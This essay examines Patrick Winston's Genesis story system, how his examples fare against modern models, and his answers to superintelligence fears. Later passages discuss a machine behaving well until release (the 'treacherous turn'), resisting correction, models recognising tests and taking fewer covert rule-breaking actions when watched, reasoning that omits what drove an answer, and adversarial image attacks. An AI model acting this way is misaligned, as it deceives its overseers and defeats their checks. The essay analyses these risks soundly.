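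They also admitted that Genesis could not read stories that people had written for other people. They had prepared about 1,000 stories for it, most of them a few sentences long, along with roughly 100 common-sense rules, and they called the results illustrations rather than demonstrations. In *Revisiting the Prepositional-Phrase Attachment Problem Using Explicit Commonsense Knowledge*, Xin, Lieberman and Chin (2021) put the same criticism more bluntly, writing that all such systems could read only "toy stories". Their own attempt to extend Genesis shows how hard that was. Given "John is playing the guitar with one string", START by default took the string to be what John was playing with. Their repair, which used ConceptNet and a neural network, chose correctly on 22 of 48 test sentences containing "with", only slightly better than guessing.

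Genesis has one advantage over the caption program. Anyone can read its rules and see how little is required for it to use the word "revenge", whereas Winston had to guess why the caption program used "young". But hand-written rules are easy to inspect partly because there are so few of them.

### The examples after ten years

Winston's remarks about particular systems have aged badly. He and Holmes resisted the idea that the best approach to stories was a neural network with billions of parameters and a vast number of examples. Language models of that kind can now read ordinary prose, answer questions about it, summarise it and compare stories, which are many of the abilities Genesis was meant to show. Winston and Holmes had declined to test Genesis statistically until other systems showed a similar range. Other systems now do, and Genesis could not compete with them on unprepared English.

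Current models can also say that a cat in a photograph is drinking. Winston's claim is still true if taken literally, because he was talking about a network trained on pictures of himself, whereas today's models have learned from enormous numbers of captioned images, including images of cats. But nobody had to give them an explicit story about thirst, so the example no longer shows that a system needs such a story to recognise drinking.

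The still-photograph objection has weakened too, because developers now train models on video. It is less certain how much those models learn about motion. In *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (2025), Krojer, Komeili and colleagues showed models pairs of nearly identical clips for which the same question has opposite answers, and gave credit only if a model got both right. People scored about 93% and the best open model about 40%, while random guessing would score 25%. Language models show a similar gap with stories. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov asked them to spot plot holes and found that they did worse as the stories grew longer. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so both results are better evidence of what models failed to understand in 2025 than of what they fail to understand now.

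Winston's example of altered pictures has held up better. Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, made faint changes to images that led three of OpenAI's models to describe something other than what the images showed more than 90% of the time. These models were far more capable than the networks Winston mocked, which suggests that general ability does not by itself remove the weakness.

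His proposed check with the old faces was a good idea, and researchers have since run experiments much like it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, such as by giving an animal an extra leg or adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. When they asked leading models to count, the models were right only about 17% of the time, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number. A model that reports four legs on an ordinary dog seems to have counted them, and only a test with an altered picture, such as a five-legged dog, shows that it may not have.

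Winston's general warning still applies even where his examples are out of date, because it concerns what readers infer about a system from a sentence it writes. They can make the same mistake with any system that writes well. As models improve, the inference is right more often. Someone who assumes a current model knows that a frisbee flies will be correct, and the model will explain the aerodynamics if asked. But when the inference is usually right, people have less reason to check it, so they may be slower to notice when it is wrong.

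Self-description is the hardest of these cases. A language model could attend a conference on itself, at least in the sense that it could spend all day answering questions about how it works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as a school textbook would.

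Language models do not always borrow their reports about themselves from textbooks, however. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into a model's network and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, the most capable model he tested detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That is more than Watson could do, but such reports are too unreliable to take on trust. Genesis gave a short, accurate account of its own steps because its programmers had designed the account as a record of those steps. A language model's account is much richer, but a listener cannot tell from the words alone which parts describe the model and which come from textbooks.

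## His response to fears of superintelligence

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told a symposium at MIT that AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, and compared its inventors to the man in the stories who is sure his pentagram and holy water will protect him. Vice's *Elon Musk* reports that he was answering an audience question in the last minutes. He wanted regulators to oversee the field.

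Winston responded to Musk's remark in August 2015, in the lecture where he also discussed parasitic semantics. His slide showed Musk's words beside a line from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s. Winston told the audience that philosophers like Dreyfus used to say AI was not possible, and that "now we've shifted from not possible to the scariest thing imaginable". He said people who had been in the field for a while couldn't help chuckling.

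Pairing Dreyfus with Musk works better as a joke than as an argument, because they were different people speaking half a century apart and neither had changed his mind. Dreyfus had not quite said "impossible" either. In the 1965 line on Winston's slide, he wrote that significant developments "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Winston partly conceded the point, saying that maybe Dreyfus was right too, because the recent achievements had needed massive amounts of computing. Winston had not included that factor in his 2011 account of the failed forecasts.

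The fear was decades old by 2014. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people might give a machine the wrong purpose and be unable to stop it in time. In 1965, the year of Dreyfus's dismissive remark about AI, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He added that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

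Even if the same commentators had switched from one view to the other, that would only show that they were unreliable, and the danger could still be real. The switch might also be sensible, because people who think a machine is impossible have no reason to fear it, and by 2014 neural networks were doing things that most of the field, including Winston, had not expected.

Noam Chomsky, Winston's colleague at MIT, had a better reason for impatience. Asked about the singularity, the idea that machines will rapidly surpass human intelligence, he replied, "I've been listening to this for 60 years." Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover* reports that he had kept hearing that computers would do one thing or another within six months. Failed forecasts, including Winston's own, are a good reason to distrust the next predicted date, but they are much weaker evidence about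 what will happen if the machines do arrive.

### The argument behind the alarm

Vice linked Musk's concern to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and argues that almost any level of skill can be combined with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running and controls more resources. So a machine much more capable than people, whose goal differs slightly from the one they intended, might take the resources it needs and resist correction without any hostility toward them. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the same institute, called the result "extinction by side-effect".

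Sceptics answer that this assumes a machine will pursue one goal single-mindedly. They say that people want to survive and get their way because they evolved to, that programs did not evolve, and that a program's makers can correct it long before it becomes powerful. These claims were easier to believe in 2015, when a captioning program wrote one sentence and stopped. Companies now sell models that work on a task for hours and find ways around obstacles. These models still don't have lasting aims of their own, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether training will produce such aims by accident and whether people would notice in time.

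In the lecture, Winston asked what people should do to protect themselves if machines "became really smart in the same ways that we're smart". He described machine learning as modern statistics, which was useful but not what he was asking about. He did not discuss Bostrom's argument, in which a machine that is good at getting results can be dangerous even if it doesn't think like a person. The most capable systems since the lecture have come from machine learning.

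### What he thought machines could become

Winston was sure that machines could, in principle, think. He assigned Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence every year and had read it 20 times. By his count, three of its pages cover the Turing test and ten cover objections to thinking machines. He concluded that Turing mainly wanted to show that there was no reason to doubt computers would think someday. He added, "That day is approaching," in a course video transcribed in GetSmarter's *The Early History of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

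Winston also rejected the common reassurance that computers can do only what people program them to do. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer in the 1840s, is remembered for saying this about such machines. Winston said she should have added that they can also do what people have taught them and what they have learned on their own, though that might not have had "the soothing effect she was looking for". His point is close to that of people who fear superintelligence, since nobody has written down in advance what a learning machine will do.

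Few of his other statements about the danger are on record. On 12 December 2017 he attended the first meeting of the AI World Society, a project to promote ethical norms in AI, at the Harvard Faculty Club. The Michael Dukakis Institute's obituary calls him an active contributor to the project, and the institute's profile lists him on its Standards and Practice Committee, but neither gives his views on risk. *A Personal Tribute to Patrick Henry Winston*, by a student he mentored, describes a conversation in May 2018 about how feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction from input to output, cannot reflect on their own actions.

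Winston's clearest late statement came in February 2019, five months before his death, at the celebration of MIT's new college of computing. The investor David Siegel said that day that researchers had to make algorithms unbiased, safe and secure to avoid a future like *Dr. Strangelove*. Winston was more cheerful and, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Addressing the promises and challenges of AI* (2019), saw no reason why computers "can't be ethical and moral like we aspire to be". Bostrom could agree with that, since his claim is that morality doesn't come automatically with intelligence and somebody has to work out how to put it there.

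### Simulation before release

Winston told his 2015 audience that his first proposal would be a little whimsical. "Maybe we ought to simulate these suckers first," he said, before turning them loose in the world. He said the simulated world should be as natural as possible and the experiments should run long enough to show people what behaviour to expect. He then suggested that our own world might be such an experiment, set up to find out whether humans are dangerous, and said that if so, "it's not going very well".

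His slide read "Will it fly?", as if the machine were an aeroplane. But an aeroplane cannot tell that it is in a wind tunnel. Winston had just said that he might be in a simulation, and a machine as clever as him could suspect the same of itself and behave well until its release. A year earlier, Bostrom had called this problem the "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates only until people can no longer correct it.

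Current models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both tests and real use. The best model told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Recognising a test also affects models' behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were aware of being tested.

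Trials are still worth running because misbehaviour in one reveals a real problem, even though good behaviour proves little. Winston was also right to ask for a natural world, which makes a test harder to recognise. But the most natural test would involve real people and real computer systems, and a developer who ran it would have more or less released the machine.

### A machine in the witness box

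Winston was more serious about his second proposal, that any system people depend on must be able to explain itself in human terms. A network that labels a picture as a school bus should also be able to explain why, and to defend itself "in something analogous to a court of law". In their 2018 report, Winston and Holmes told "anxious futurists" that machines able to record their experiences as stories and explain themselves were "our only hope for safety".

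Winston's example of how Genesis might work came from a study by the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng, who asked American and Chinese graduate students why a Chinese student named Lu had murdered his adviser and a fellow student, Shan. The Chinese students gave about twice as much weight as the Americans did to circumstances, such as American individualism. Winston's group wrote a short version of the story, set Genesis to model a Chinese reader, and asked it whether Lu killed Shan because America is individualistic.

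The story does not mention individualism, so at first Genesis has nothing to connect with the murder. It then follows small recipes written in English. To decide whether one thing caused another, it checks that both are in the story and looks for a chain of causes between them. If the supposed cause is missing, it checks whether the reader it is modelling believes in it. When it models a Chinese reader, it finds the belief, adds it to the story, applies its rules again, finds a chain and answers yes. When it models an American reader, it finds no such belief and answers no.

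Genesis can read the record of its own questions, checks and conclusions as another story, because the sentences have the same form as those about Lu or Macbeth. Turing's paper listed things that people said machines could never do, including being the subject of their own thought, and Winston said Genesis now did this. Nautilus' *The Storytelling Computer* (2019) describes how Winston clicked a box called "self-story" when a journalist visited him in 2017, and the program's steps appeared in a window labelled "Introspection".

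The record leaves out, for example, how the program searches for a chain of causes. Winston and Holmes call this search a "just-do-it" method, meaning that the program runs it without recording how it works. They compared it to drinking from a glass, where a person can describe reaching and lifting but can't say how they close their fingers. They also listed Genesis's model of its own problem solving as work in progress, so their only hope for safety was an unfinished prototype from their own laboratory.

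Genesis could also slant a story. When Winston's group told it to make the woodcutter in *Hansel and Gretel* likeable, it emphasised his good deeds and removed his lies. With another setting, it brought up the witch's crimes to make him look better. Winston said he was carefully avoiding the word "propaganda". He did not connect this with his safety proposal, but a machine that can leave out facts to make a character likeable could also leave out facts to make itself look better. Courts cross-examine defendants and look for other evidence because they expect defendants to do this.

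Genesis could answer what-if questions about a story, which suggests a way to test a machine's explanation of its decisions. In one story, George shoots Alex, who is brandishing a knife, and Genesis calls it self-defence. When asked what would follow if Alex had not brandished the knife, Genesis removes that sentence, reads the story again and finds "spiteful violence". Someone could likewise remove the reason a machine gives for a decision and see whether the decision changes, as it often should if that reason is the real one.

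In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) similarly slipped hints about the answer into questions and picked out the cases where a model had evidently used them. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that a system can give a fluent explanation that leaves out what determined its answer, a possibility Winston's proposal does not account for. Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot solve a problem without it, though better models can solve more problems without writing anything down.

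### Human survival

Winston ended his lecture by saying that human intelligence must be understood. This was his version of the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed, which Cato is said to have repeated at the end of every speech. Winston said many people considered AI products dangerous, but he thought understanding our own intelligence was "essential to the survival of the species".

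He gave little reason for this, but an earlier example in the lecture suggests one. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, the Americans knew that the Viet Cong were preparing to attack and would lose. They also knew that the Viet Cong knew they would lose, so they expected no attack. The Israelis reasoned in the same way about Egypt in 1973. Both attacks came, and Winston and Holmes attributed them to political rather than military motives. Genesis aligned the two stories with a method that biologists use to compare DNA sequences, and used each to fill gaps in the other. Winston hoped that such programs would one day help political analysts the way spreadsheets help financial analysts.

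Winston seems to have been thinking at least partly of the danger people pose to each other when they misread each other's motives. His joke about the simulation suggests the same concern. The concern is reasonable, but it does not answer Bostrom, because people could understand themselves very well and still give a powerful machine the wrong goal. Self-knowledge might help them choose a goal, but they would still need a way to check that the machine was pursuing it.
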